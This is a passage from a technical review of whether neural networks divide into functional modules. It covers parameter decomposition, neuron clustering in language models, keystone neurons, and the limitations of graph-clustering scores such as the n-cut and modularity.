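Subspaces did far better than neurons in the VGG networks, even though their activation function makes the neurons' axes matter. In the ResNets, subspaces did little or no better than neurons. The researchers suspect that ResNets encode style in a way that a linear map cannot easily separate. Whatever the reason, hidden subspaces for these two functions do not explain the poor separation that Filan and colleagues found in ResNets.

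The language experiments used the same method to separate grammar from meaning. One block had to match sentences with the same grammatical template but different words, and the other had to match paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, grouping neurons did not help. With an invertible matrix, the meaning block found the correct grammatical match about 5% as often as the grammar block did, and the grammar block found the correct paraphrase about 21% as often as the meaning block did. The researchers note that paraphrases often share many words, which makes the result for meaning less impressive.

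None of these image and language experiments ablated a block in the running model. They show that an analyst can read content and style, or grammar and meaning, from different subspaces, but not that the model uses those subspaces separately. The motion and colour networks illustrate this difference. An older method found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As a next step, Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace and checking whether the model gets worse at recognizing objects but not textures.

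The method also requires researchers to choose the functions in advance. They pick two, supply examples of each, and test whether a layer separates them. Clustering at least tries to discover parts that nobody has thought of. It is an open question whether this method extends to more than two functions, and by itself it does not produce a list of a network's parts.

### Dividing the weights instead

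Parameter decomposition looks for parts without a list of functions. It divides the weights, which perform the calculations, rather than the neurons or the activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it reads its input along one direction, v, and writes its result along one direction, u. In the rotated network, the first subcomponent could read a and write it along (1, 1)/√2, and the second could read b and write it along (−1, 1)/√2. These two matrices add up exactly to the weights that had a C of 0.5.

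Many other pairs of matrices add up to the same weights. One pair corresponds to the two hidden neurons, the first reading a − b and the second a + b. The method chooses between pairs by checking which subcomponents each input needs. If b is zero, the pair that reads a and b separately needs only one subcomponent, while the other pair needs both. This works only if some inputs use one function without the other. If a and b always appeared together, counting subcomponents would not favor either pair.

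A matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the three features that share two neurons could have three subcomponents. Neither a partition of the neurons nor an invertible matrix allows this.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested an early version on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered those mechanisms. A year later, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved version to a complete, though small, language model. It works as follows:

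1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a small leftover term.
2. Train a second network to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for every position in a text.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between.
4. Choose some masks at random and others by searching for the masks that do the most damage.
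5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importances so that the masked model's predictions stay close to the original's, while keeping the importances as low as possible.

The last step includes an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important for many inputs. Without it, one subcomponent could perform two unrelated functions that are never needed for the same input.

The search for damaging masks, which the researchers call adversarial ablation, is meant to prevent false explanations. Suppose two subcomponents push a prediction in opposite directions by equal amounts. Switching off both changes nothing, so a simple ablation would suggest that neither matters. But switching off only one changes the prediction, so the method has to count both as important.

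A more extreme case is a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a separate component for each training example. Each component would be designed to give the right output for its own example and declared unimportant for all others. Every input would need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. This trick fails if the unimportant components can be switched on in any combination, because they would disrupt one another's outputs.

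### What the decomposition found

The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 weight matrices (all except those that convert words to activations and back) into 38,912 possible subcomponents. About 10,000 ended up in use, and on average only 205 mattered at any one position in a text.

Many subcomponents had recognisable roles. One in the third layer mattered for emoticons, and changing the direction it writes to made the model more likely to continue emoticons with the letter "o". The researchers call this example cherry-picked. A standard fine-tuning method made the same change with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples.

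In the attention layers, subcomponents typically spanned several attention heads. This supports the view that a network's visible units, both neurons and attention heads, are the wrong way to divide it.

The decomposition is only roughly faithful to the model. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the subcomponents of nonzero importance switched on, it rose to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. A bigger problem is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can change the output drastically. The researchers searched for damaging masks and used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the masked model's predictions moved from the original's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

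Bushnaq and colleagues argue against expecting perfect robustness, since a determined search can exploit harmless noise in parts the model isn't using. They would still like the decomposition to be much more robust than it is.

It is also unclear whether this is the only correct way to divide the model. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average similarity of the matrices was 0.28, where 1 means identical. Before training it was 0.01, so the runs find related but not identical parts. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, looking for a single correct partition, whether of neurons or of anything else, would be a mistake.

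### Grouping the subcomponents

Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices must combine several subcomponents. The 2025 toy networks were simple enough for people to see which subcomponents belonged together, and the researchers left an explicit grouping method for later. Bushnaq and colleagues supplied one in 2026, and it again uses clustering.

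They choose groups by the length of the description that an analyst would need. A group is active at a position in a text if any of its subcomponents is important there. For k groups, let sᵢ be the number of positions where group i is active, and let rᵢ be the number of subcomponents in it. The cost is

cost = sum over groups of sᵢ × (log₂k + α × rᵢ)

The term log₂k is the number of bits needed to specify which of the k groups is active. The other term is the length of the description of what is in the group, and α sets how much this matters.

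Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that log₂k is 10, and α is 1. Two subcomponents in separate groups, each active at 100 positions, have a total cost of 2 × 100 × 11 = 2,200. If they are always active together, merging them lowers the cost to about 100 × 12 = 1,200. If they are never active together, the merged group is active at 200 positions and the cost rises to about 2,400, so they should stay separate. Merging lowers the cost if each is active at more than about a sixth of the positions where the other is active.

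The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups in pairs, usually choosing one of the pairs that lower the cost most. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the cost. The merges form a hierarchy of smaller groups inside larger ones, but the researchers use only one level and don't test whether the others mean anything.

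Bushnaq and colleagues used clustering "only rarely", because most subcomponents were understandable by themselves, and they didn't tune α carefully. The method also compares importances only at the same position in a text, although attention moves information between positions. It may therefore never group two subcomponents that always work together from different positions.

Even a well-tuned version would group subcomponents by when they are active, not by whether one uses the other's result. If a detector for loops and a detector for strokes are always active together, the algorithm will merge them even if they exchange no information. It also assigns each subcomponent to only one group, even when several mechanisms share it. Parameter decomposition has so far been better at finding small parts than at assembling them into modules.

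### From small parts to composition

The clearest case of parts that build on each other comes from a toy transformer. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a model with two attention layers, each with one head. Its input was a sequence of symbols with a special marker at a random position and again at the end. The model had to predict the symbol that followed the first marker.

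This takes two steps. The network must first record, at the symbol after the first marker, that this symbol follows a marker. At the final marker, it must then find that symbol and copy its identity. The decomposition recovered both steps. It used a single subcomponent in five of the six matrices it covered and 11 in the last one, which carries the copied symbol and must distinguish 128 possibilities. The parts have different jobs, and the second step depends on the first, so this is composition on a very small scale. But the researchers knew the solution in advance and built the task to require it.

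Christensen and Smith also decomposed the language model GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found subcomponents in the first layer whose removal made the model much less likely to name the correct sport for one athlete but had little effect on its answer for the other. This resembles a double dissociation, but between two isolated facts rather than two functions that combine.

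The 67-million-parameter model provides a few examples from ordinary text. In one, a subcomponent that is active on certain linking verbs (verbs such as "is") works with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how subcomponents affect one another when the model chooses a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket. These traces describe chains of specific parts, which is more than any clustering of neurons has produced.

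These chains are still far from a composite partition of the model. The researchers traced them by hand for a few prompts. The resulting diagrams give estimates of how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not how the second computes its output from its input, so nobody could use them to compute the model's answer. To explain the whole model, researchers would have to combine many such local explanations, and each would have to remain true when the subcomponents from the others were switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

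## The view that language models do contain modules of neurons

The clustering studies behind the 2022 conclusion mostly examined image classifiers trained on a single task. A network that only classifies digits gains little from dividing its neurons among different jobs. A language model has to predict the next word of any text, which may require grammar, arithmetic or inferring what a character feels. If modules form only in networks with many different jobs, the early studies mostly examined networks that would not contain them.

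Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, suggest why a language model would benefit from using separate neurons for different tasks. If arithmetic and grammar depend on the same neurons, a weight change that improves arithmetic may damage grammar, and two calculations that run at the same time may corrupt each other. Ordinary training could therefore favour separation even though the loss does not penalise connections. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite a 2022 experiment in which convolutional networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects split into two subnetworks without any special training. The variety of tasks may therefore matter more than whether the input is pictures or text.

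The early searches may also have been too weak to find modules. Most grouped neurons by their connections or correlated activity, whereas newer studies group them by the kinds of text they respond to or by their estimated effect on the model's answer.

### Experts inside ordinary language models

The idea that language models contain groups of specialised neurons is older than the survey. It is based on mixture-of-experts models, whose designers divide each feed-forward layer into groups of neurons called experts. A small network called the router activates only a few experts for each input. An ordinary language model has no router, but its neurons might still form similar groups.

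This is easy to test because a feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron (the neuron's activation times its outgoing weights) plus a constant. Sorting the terms into groups leaves the sum unchanged, and skipping a group only drops its terms. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) split the feed-forward layers of trained models into experts in this way and built routers to choose among them. The converted models used 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters and kept over 95% of their original performance on a range of tasks.

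This would be hard to achieve unless neurons that are active together were in the same expert. Suppose that 10% of a layer's neurons are active on a given input and are spread across experts at random. With 32 neurons per expert, only about 3% of the experts would contain no active neurons, so a router could skip almost no experts without losing some of the signal. The result is evidence that neurons form groups that switch on and off together, although routing would also be easier if the model still worked well with some neurons missing. It does not show that each expert has a distinct function, because two experts could perform the same function on different inputs.

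*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reports that individual neurons mostly specialise in one function, and that neurons with the same specialty cluster in certain groups, called experts. Perturbing the activations of such an expert significantly affected the function its neurons specialise in. A double dissociation would also require the same perturbation to leave other functions intact.

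The study also followed models through training and found that the division into groups settled early, before the functions of individual neurons did. This suggests that modules form first and the details within them develop later, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary training rarely produces modules.

### Sorting neurons and texts together

A researcher who starts with a list of functions can find only those functions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoided this by sorting neurons and texts at the same time. Each of their modules is a set of neurons and a set of texts on which they are unusually active.

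They ran 7,000 texts through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each text, they averaged every feed-forward neuron's absolute activation over the whole text. They then subtracted the neuron's average over all texts and divided by its standard deviation. A score of 1 means the neuron is one standard deviation more active on this text than its average.

The search looks for the partition into K modules with the highest value of

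objective = A × B

A is the average score over all pairs of a neuron and a text that share a module. B rewards modules of similar size. If sᵢ is the number of neurons in module i times the number of texts in it, then

B = K / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_K)

This is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which drops sharply if even one module is tiny. Yu and colleagues explain that without it, the search might produce one huge module and many very small ones.

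In a small example with four neurons and four texts, two neurons score 1 on the two programming texts and −1 on the two stories, and the other two do the reverse. The obvious partition has A = 1 and two modules of size 4, so B = 4 and the objective is 4. Moving one programming neuron into the story module lowers A to 0.5. The module sizes become 2 and 6, which lowers B to 3, and the objective falls to 1.5.

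The algorithm alternates between neurons and texts:

1. Start from a rough partition, for example one from k-means.
2. Keep the texts where they are, and move each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest objective.
3. Keep the neurons where they are, and do the same for each text.
4. Repeat until nothing moves.

No move lowers the objective, but the algorithm may still stop at a partition that is not the best one.

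Yu and colleagues compared their method with several standard ones, including k-means and spectral clustering. They also tested whether the modules say anything about a text's subject. For 1,400 new texts, they measured how active each group of neurons was and had a simple classifier guess the text's category from those numbers alone. There were seven equally common categories in the data, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. These are the results for the largest model:

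| Modules | Method | A | B (millions) | Objective (millions) | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | k-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| 10 | Spectral clustering | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |
| 10 | Yu and colleagues | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |
| 20 | k-means | 0.903 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 79.3% |
| 20 | Spectral clustering | 0.834 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.3% |
| 20 | Yu and colleagues | 1.008 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 81.8% |

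With 20 modules, the new method's objective is over 20 times that of k-means, but almost all of the difference comes from B. Its neurons are only about 12% more active on their own texts. The other methods are not designed to maximise B, so they score much lower on an objective that includes it. There is also no obvious reason why a real model should use about the same number of neurons for each function.

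The category test is fairer, because none of the methods used the categories to form groups. The new method also does best on this test, but with 20 modules it leads k-means by only 2.5 percentage points and spectral clustering by 4.5. The better search seems to improve the groups somewhat, though it does not reveal modules that ordinary clustering missed entirely.

### From 10 modules to 20

The researchers named the modules by giving another language model the texts that most activated each one and asking what those texts had in common. In the 3-billion-parameter model, modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether the search used 10, 15 or 20 modules. The larger modules also seemed to split into narrower ones. When the number of modules rose from 10 to 20, the algorithmic programming module was replaced by several, including one for analysing and debugging code and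 one for software and system programming. The general writing module was replaced by three, for creative, formal and professional writing.

There is only weak evidence that this is the nested structure a composite partition should have, although it looks like it. The algorithm doesn't require a narrow module's neurons to come from the broad module it resembles. Yu and colleagues infer the hierarchy from plots and labels at different values of K, so the neurons may be less neatly nested than the labels.

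The sample also favoured texts about a single subject. Yu and colleagues kept only texts that clearly fitted one of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. A text that called for both programming and writing was therefore unlikely to be included.

Yu and colleagues' method puts every neuron in exactly one module. This makes the result a true partition, but it assumes the exclusivity that an analyst would want to test. Suppose a neuron that responds to brackets has an average score of 1.0 on programming texts and 0.9 on mathematics. If the method puts it in the programming module, it can't also be in the mathematics module, and the final map doesn't show the overlap. Yu and colleagues say they imposed this rule to simplify the problem. They regard a neuron's module as its primary function and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards.

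Most seriously, they don't report ablating any module. A group whose neurons respond to the same inputs may still matter less than random neurons, as with the image classifiers of Hod and colleagues.

### Neurons for four kinds of task

Han and colleagues did test what their neurons were for, by giving six language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks of four kinds. The language tasks included subject-verb agreement, and the formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and code. The physical reasoning tasks included judging whether an object floats or sinks, and the social reasoning tasks included judging what someone feels or wants. The researchers chose these four kinds because neuroscience links each to a different network in the human brain, although they note that nobody has tested many of the individual tasks on people's brains.

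Every task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", while "The key on the table" should continue with "is". The researchers estimated each neuron's importance with a method called attribution patching:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × g

Here g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and g is 0.2, its score is 0.5. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two versions and affects the answer.

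For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds, which means that two tasks of the same kind shared about 23% of their selected neurons and two tasks of different kinds about 6%. Random sets of this size would share only about 0.1%, so even the 6% shows that the four kinds are far from completely separate. But in all six models, tasks of the same kind shared many more neurons than tasks of different kinds.

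They then ablated the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Kind of task | Own neurons ablated, other tasks of this kind | Own neurons ablated, tasks of other kinds | Other kinds' neurons ablated, tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 1.91 |
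| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.72 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation, much stronger than the one clustering produced in image classifiers. The result for physical reasoning is weaker but still statistically significant, and the result for social reasoning is not significant in either direction. The language result is also striking because Saha and colleagues could not separate grammar from meaning using groups of neurons in GPT-2 XL, though they ran a different test on a much older model.

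To illustrate the pattern in ordinary prose, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how leaving a rubber band in a hot car would change it. With its language neurons switched off, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. With its physical reasoning neurons switched off, it wrote grammatical sentences that were wrong about the physics. For this demonstration, the researchers switched off 5% of the neurons instead of 0.1% so that the effects would be visible in a single answer.

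### Could vocabulary explain the result?

Tasks of the same kind tend to use similar words, so the shared neurons might be responding to vocabulary rather than contributing to a particular kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues give two replies.

They repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2-small, which does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. Only the language tasks separated from the rest. GPT-2 was trained on ordinary text full of words about objects and people, so if vocabulary explained the overlap, all four kinds of task should have separated there too.

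They also grouped the 46 tasks by the similarity of their wording and compared the groups with the four intended kinds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the best of four measures of wording scored 0.39, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Tasks of the same kind also shared more neurons than their wording predicted, whichever measure they used.

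These replies rule out vocabulary as the whole explanation, but format may still contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a question, and some of the neurons these tasks share may respond to that template.

### How much depends on the selected neurons

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with those from the other version of the same problem, instead of switching the neurons off. This helps to explain why the ablation had so little effect on other kinds of task. For example, 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have identical grammar, so a neuron that tracks only grammar has almost the same activation in both. Swapping the two values changes almost nothing, even if the model couldn't process the problem without that neuron.

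Fortunately, the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with two ordinary kinds of ablation, setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation. The effect of a group on other kinds of task stayed below one percentage point, so the selectivity is real. But the effect on tasks of the same kind was much smaller than before:

| Kind of task | Values from the other version | Average values | Zero |
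|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The researchers expected this, because values from the other version push the model towards the wrong answer. They prefer to use those values because averages and zeros can put a model in a state it never enters in normal use. But such a state would be more likely to add damage than to hide it, so the smaller figures are the better guide to how much the model needs these neurons. Because the model keeps most of its accuracy without them, the specialization is only partial.

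The groups are also very small. Each of the 46 tasks has a group containing 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons, so together the groups cover at most 4.6% of these neurons, and the rest belong to no group. Han and colleagues did not examine attention heads. They claim only that different kinds of task rely on largely distinct neurons, not that they have found a partition.

Enlarging the groups did not give the researchers a clean partition either. When they selected the top 5% of neurons for each task, tasks of the same kind shared about 25% of them and tasks of different kinds about 19%. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating these larger groups lowered accuracy by 43.0 percentage points on tasks of the same kind and 16.6 on tasks of other kinds. The researchers point out that larger sets are bound to overlap more, and that specialization is concentrated in the highest-scoring neurons. This defends their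 own claim well, but it makes it less likely that every neuron can be assigned to a module.

### A few neurons that everything depends on

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are active across different kinds of task. They gave each model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then ablated these neurons, starting with the most active, and called the resulting sets "keystone neurons". Typically, fewer than 0.2% of a model's neurons are keystone neurons. The paper uses a broader definition of a neuron than usual, which also includes the individual outputs of attention layers' weight matrices.

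In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the set has 90 neurons out of more than a million. Setting them to zero had this effect on four standard tests:

| | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Without 90 random neurons | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| Without the 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

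The scores of all the models Ji and colleagues tested fell to zero in the same way. The general knowledge test is multiple-choice with four options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge should still get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the models could no longer produce a usable answer. Different prompts led to nearly the same neurons, with an average overlap of at least 73% in every model and usually over 80%.

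These neurons do not fit into any partition by function. A module that contained all of them would appear necessary for everything the model does. If a search spread them across several modules, ablating any of those modules might damage the whole model for reasons unrelated to that module's supposed function. An analyst could set these neurons aside as a common core and divide only the rest, but would then have to explain what the core does.

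The methods of Yu and Han would also tend to overlook keystone neurons, whose activity is high on average and varies little relative to that average. Yu and colleagues subtract each neuron's average and magnify the remaining variation, so a neuron strongly active on every text would join a module because of small differences between texts. Han and colleagues score neurons by how much their activation differs between two versions of a problem, so a neuron with the same activation in both would score zero even if the model could not work without it. Searches designed to find specialised neurons may therefore make a model look more modular than it is.

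Ji and colleagues tested models with up to about 47 billion parameters, counting every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and acknowledge that much larger models may differ. They also chose four abilities as a practical stand-in for everything a model can do. Neither limitation weakens the finding that a few neurons in the models they tested are necessary for all four abilities.

### Topics and steps

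Even perfect modules for topics such as programming, writing and mathematics would not explain how a model does these things. A composite partition needs modules for the steps of the computation. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The library closes in an hour, and the walk takes 20 minutes, so you can leave in …". It has to convert the hour to 60 minutes, subtract 20 and put the result into words. Subtraction is also useful for prices, football scores and computer programs. A method that sorts neurons by topic would have to assign each subtraction neuron to one of these topics, so it would have no module for subtraction.

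Many of the modules that Yu and colleagues found are clearly of this topical kind. When they asked for five modules, the labelling model described the modules' texts as instructions to play a role, short direct questions, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and competitive programming problems. These labels describe what a user typed, and an analyst could not combine them to work out how the model reached an answer. Narrower labels, such as creative, formal and professional writing, still describe topics rather than the steps the model takes to reach an answer.

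The neurons that Han and colleagues selected correspond somewhat more closely to steps in a computation. Arithmetic problems written in digits use many of the same neurons as arithmetic problems written in words, so at least some of these neurons seem to respond to the calculation rather than the notation. Csordás and colleagues did not find this kind of reuse in small networks, which learned the same addition twice. But "formal reasoning" is still a broad category that includes sorting numbers, checking syllogisms and predicting what a program prints.

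Results from both studies hint at the order in which modules work. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one module for non-English text has most of its neurons in the early and late layers and few in the middle. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model converts such text into an internal form centred on English, processes it and converts it back. Han and colleagues found that only language neurons had a substantial presence in the early layers. They propose that the model first parses the text and then passes the result to its reasoning neurons.

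If reasoning depended on the language neurons in that way, ablating them should have damaged reasoning as well as grammar. But reasoning was barely affected, even when the researchers set the neurons to zero. One possible reason is that they scored each neuron only at the last word of the prompt, just before the answer. This would favour neurons that help choose the next word over those that process earlier words, so the selected groups may not include the neurons that parse the problem. Han and colleagues leave it to future work to trace how a language system supplies a reasoning system with its input.

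## Whether the methods would detect composite structure if it were present

A failed search for modules is good evidence that a network has none only if the search would probably have found any that existed. It is doubtful that these searches would find composite partitions. The scores they use can miss groups that are small, nested or uneven in size, and in experiments on tasks with known parts, clustering has detected those parts only some of the time.

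### Choosing the number of groups

Minimizing the n-cut cannot determine how many modules a network has. Merging two groups never raises the n-cut, and a single group that contains the whole network has an n-cut of 0, the lowest possible. *A Greedy Strategy for Graph Cut* (2024) describes an algorithm that starts with every node in its own group and keeps merging the pair that lowers the n-cut most. Without a preset number of groups, the algorithm would continue until only one group was left.

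Reversing the n-cut so that higher scores are better does not help. *GANC* (Tabatabaei, Coates and Rabbat, 2011) uses such a score, normalized association, which is the number of groups, k, minus the n-cut. In its example of two unconnected chains of four nodes each, treating each chain as a group scores 2, but cutting both chains in half scores 2.67, so the highest-scoring partition splits both true groups.

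The analyst therefore has to choose k, the number of groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* used 12 in most experiments. Dividing a network into 12 groups would combine many of its modules if it had 40, and split modules if it had three.

A better approach is to try many values of k and look for a sudden change in the score. Let A(k) be the best normalized association found with k groups. Tabatabaei and colleagues choose the k with the highest

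curvature(k) = 2A(k) − A(k − 1) − A(k + 1)

This measure is large when going from k − 1 to k groups improves the score a lot and adding one more group improves it little. The tests used artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, with 20 to 50 nodes in each true group. When 50% of edges ran between groups, the most thorough version found the right number of groups in 87% of graphs. When 60% of edges ran between groups, it found the right number in 77% of graphs, while an algorithm that maximizes Q never did.

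Modules are probably harder to detect in trained networks than in the artificial graphs. In the fully connected image classifiers that Filan and colleagues divided into 12 groups, between 68% and 84% of a typical group's connection weight was on connections to other groups. These figures are only roughly comparable with those for the artificial graphs, which had more groups and unweighted edges. But a method that works when 60% of edges run between groups might well fail to detect real modules in such networks.

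### Small modules beside large ones

Filan and colleagues note that a low n-cut indicates good separation as long as the groups have roughly equal volumes. The modules of a composite network would probably be unequal. In Csordás and colleagues' experiments, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. In the digit-adding network, deciding whether to carry a ten should take far fewer neurons than reading a digit.

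Nadler and Galun (2006) show in *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering* that spectral clustering can miss clusters that are present. They scattered 1,000 points on a plane in one large cloud and two small ones, joined nearby points with heavy edges, and computed the eigenvectors that spectral clustering uses. The second eigenvector separated the large cloud from the small ones. The third and fourth described only positions inside the large cloud, and the fifth was the first to separate the two small clouds from each other. Standard spectral clustering with k = 3 uses only the first three eigenvectors, so it could not find the three clouds.

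They explain this with a random walk that moves from point to point along the edges. The first few eigenvectors describe the slowest parts of this process. If the walk takes longer to spread through the large cloud than to cross between the small ones, the early eigenvectors describe movement within the large cloud. Running k-means on five eigenvectors didn't give satisfactory results either. The data were points on a plane, but the algorithm is of the same kind as those used to group neurons, and nothing about neural networks prevents the same problem.

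### The resolution limit

An algorithm that maximizes Q can choose the number of groups itself, but it tends to merge small ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) demonstrate this in *Resolution limit in community detection* with 30 cliques, each made up of five nodes that are all connected to one another. The cliques form a ring, with a single edge from each clique to the next, so each clique is clearly a module.

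Each clique has 10 internal edges and the ring adds 30 more, for a total of 330. Q is the fraction of edges inside groups minus the fraction expected by chance:

- each clique as its own group: 300/330 − 30 × (1/30)² = 0.876
- neighbouring cliques in pairs: 315/330 − 15 × (1/15)² = 0.888

The partition with the higher Q combines cliques that are separate modules. In the ring of 30 cliques, merging two neighbors raises the fraction of edges that fall within groups by 1/330, but raises the fraction expected by chance by only 1/450, so Q increases. With n cliques, the two increases are 1/(11n) and 2/n², so merging raises Q when there are more than 22 cliques. Whether Q favors merging two neighboring cliques therefore depends on how many cliques are in the rest of the ring.

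Fortunato and Barthélemy show that the problem is general. Two equal modules joined by one edge, each with one more edge to the rest of the network, can go undetected if each has fewer than √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the total number of edges. Modules with many outside connections can go undetected even when they are much larger, each containing up to a quarter of all edges.

Maximizing Q is especially likely to miss modules nested inside larger ones. Consider a hypothetical layer of 64 neurons, the size that Lange and colleagues studied, with four large groups of 16 that each contain four subgroups of four. Suppose similarity is 1 within a subgroup, 0.1 between subgroups of the same large group, and 0 otherwise. Q is 0.65 for the 16 subgroups and 0.75 for the four large groups, so maximizing Q favors the large groups even though neurons are ten times as similar within subgroups as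 between subgroups of the same large group. Lange and colleagues rarely found more than six groups in a layer, and maximizing Q could have hidden smaller groups inside those.

The n-cut seems to escape this limit, but only in a narrow sense. In *Axioms for graph clustering quality functions*, Van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2013) classify it as "local", meaning that changes in a distant part of the graph don't affect which of two groupings of the nodes in this part scores better. They write that no local score has the limit Fortunato and Barthélemy described, although elsewhere in the paper they warn that locality alone doesn't guarantee this. They also point out that a score with a preferred number of groups is not local. The n-cut is of little use unless the analyst fixes the number of groups, k. On the ring, the true cliques have the lowest n-cut when k = 30, but when k = 12 every partition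 has to merge some of them.

*Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) raises a related objection to formal definitions of the resolution limit. A method that treats each connected piece of a graph as one group satisfies a standard definition of "resolution-limit-free" but would put the entire ring in a single group.

Clustering each group again can recover some of what a single partition hides. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) reports three runs of a hierarchical algorithm on a ring of 24 cliques. Each time, the algorithm merged several cliques at the first level and correctly separated them all at the second. In the 64-neuron example, clustering one large group alone would give a Q of 0.46 for its four subgroups, compared with 0 for leaving it whole.

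Filan, Hod, Lange and their colleagues divided networks into groups at only one level, so their methods could have revealed at most one level of a nested structure. An analyst who splits the groups further also needs a shuffle baseline at every level.

### Two images at once

The mathematics doesn't show how much these limits matter in practice, so researchers have also run tests on tasks with known parts. Filan and colleagues squeezed two images side by side into one picture. In the "halves-same" datasets, both images belonged to the same class, and that class was the answer. In "halves-diff", the classes were random, and the answer was the last digit of the sum of the two digits (or of the class numbers, for clothing). A network could solve the second task by processing each image separately and combining the results at the end, so they expected networks trained on it to be more clusterable.

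These are the average n-cuts for fully connected networks with 12 groups:

| Images | Pruned | Same class | Shuffles | Different classes | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 10.04 | 10.10 | 9.87 | 10.31 |
| Digits | Yes | 8.92 | 9.04 | 8.46 | 9.18 |
| Clothing | No | 9.78 | 9.92 | 9.88 | 10.25 |
| Clothing | Yes | 8.45 | 8.80 | 8.64 | 9.05 |

In every row, the networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles on the separable task. All ten networks trained on different classes were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles, both before and after pruning. The n-cut itself was lower on the separable task only for digits, and was slightly higher for clothing.

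The differences look tiny partly because there are twelve groups. Suppose training had split every layer into equal halves with no connections between them. Twelve equal groups chosen at random, six in each half, would have an n-cut of about 10, compared with 11 in an undivided network. Even a perfect division into two would therefore lower this n-cut by only about 1, so the gap of 0.72 for pruned digit networks is large by that standard.

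Other explanations are possible, though. The pruned networks that memorized random noise had n-cuts about 0.41 below their shuffles, the same gap as the pruned clothing networks here, even though they had no separable tasks to learn. The "different" task is also harder, with accuracies of about 92% for digits and 72% for clothing, compared with 99% and 94% for the "same" task. The n-cut measures only how separate the groups are, so it can't be used to determine whether any group processed just the left image.

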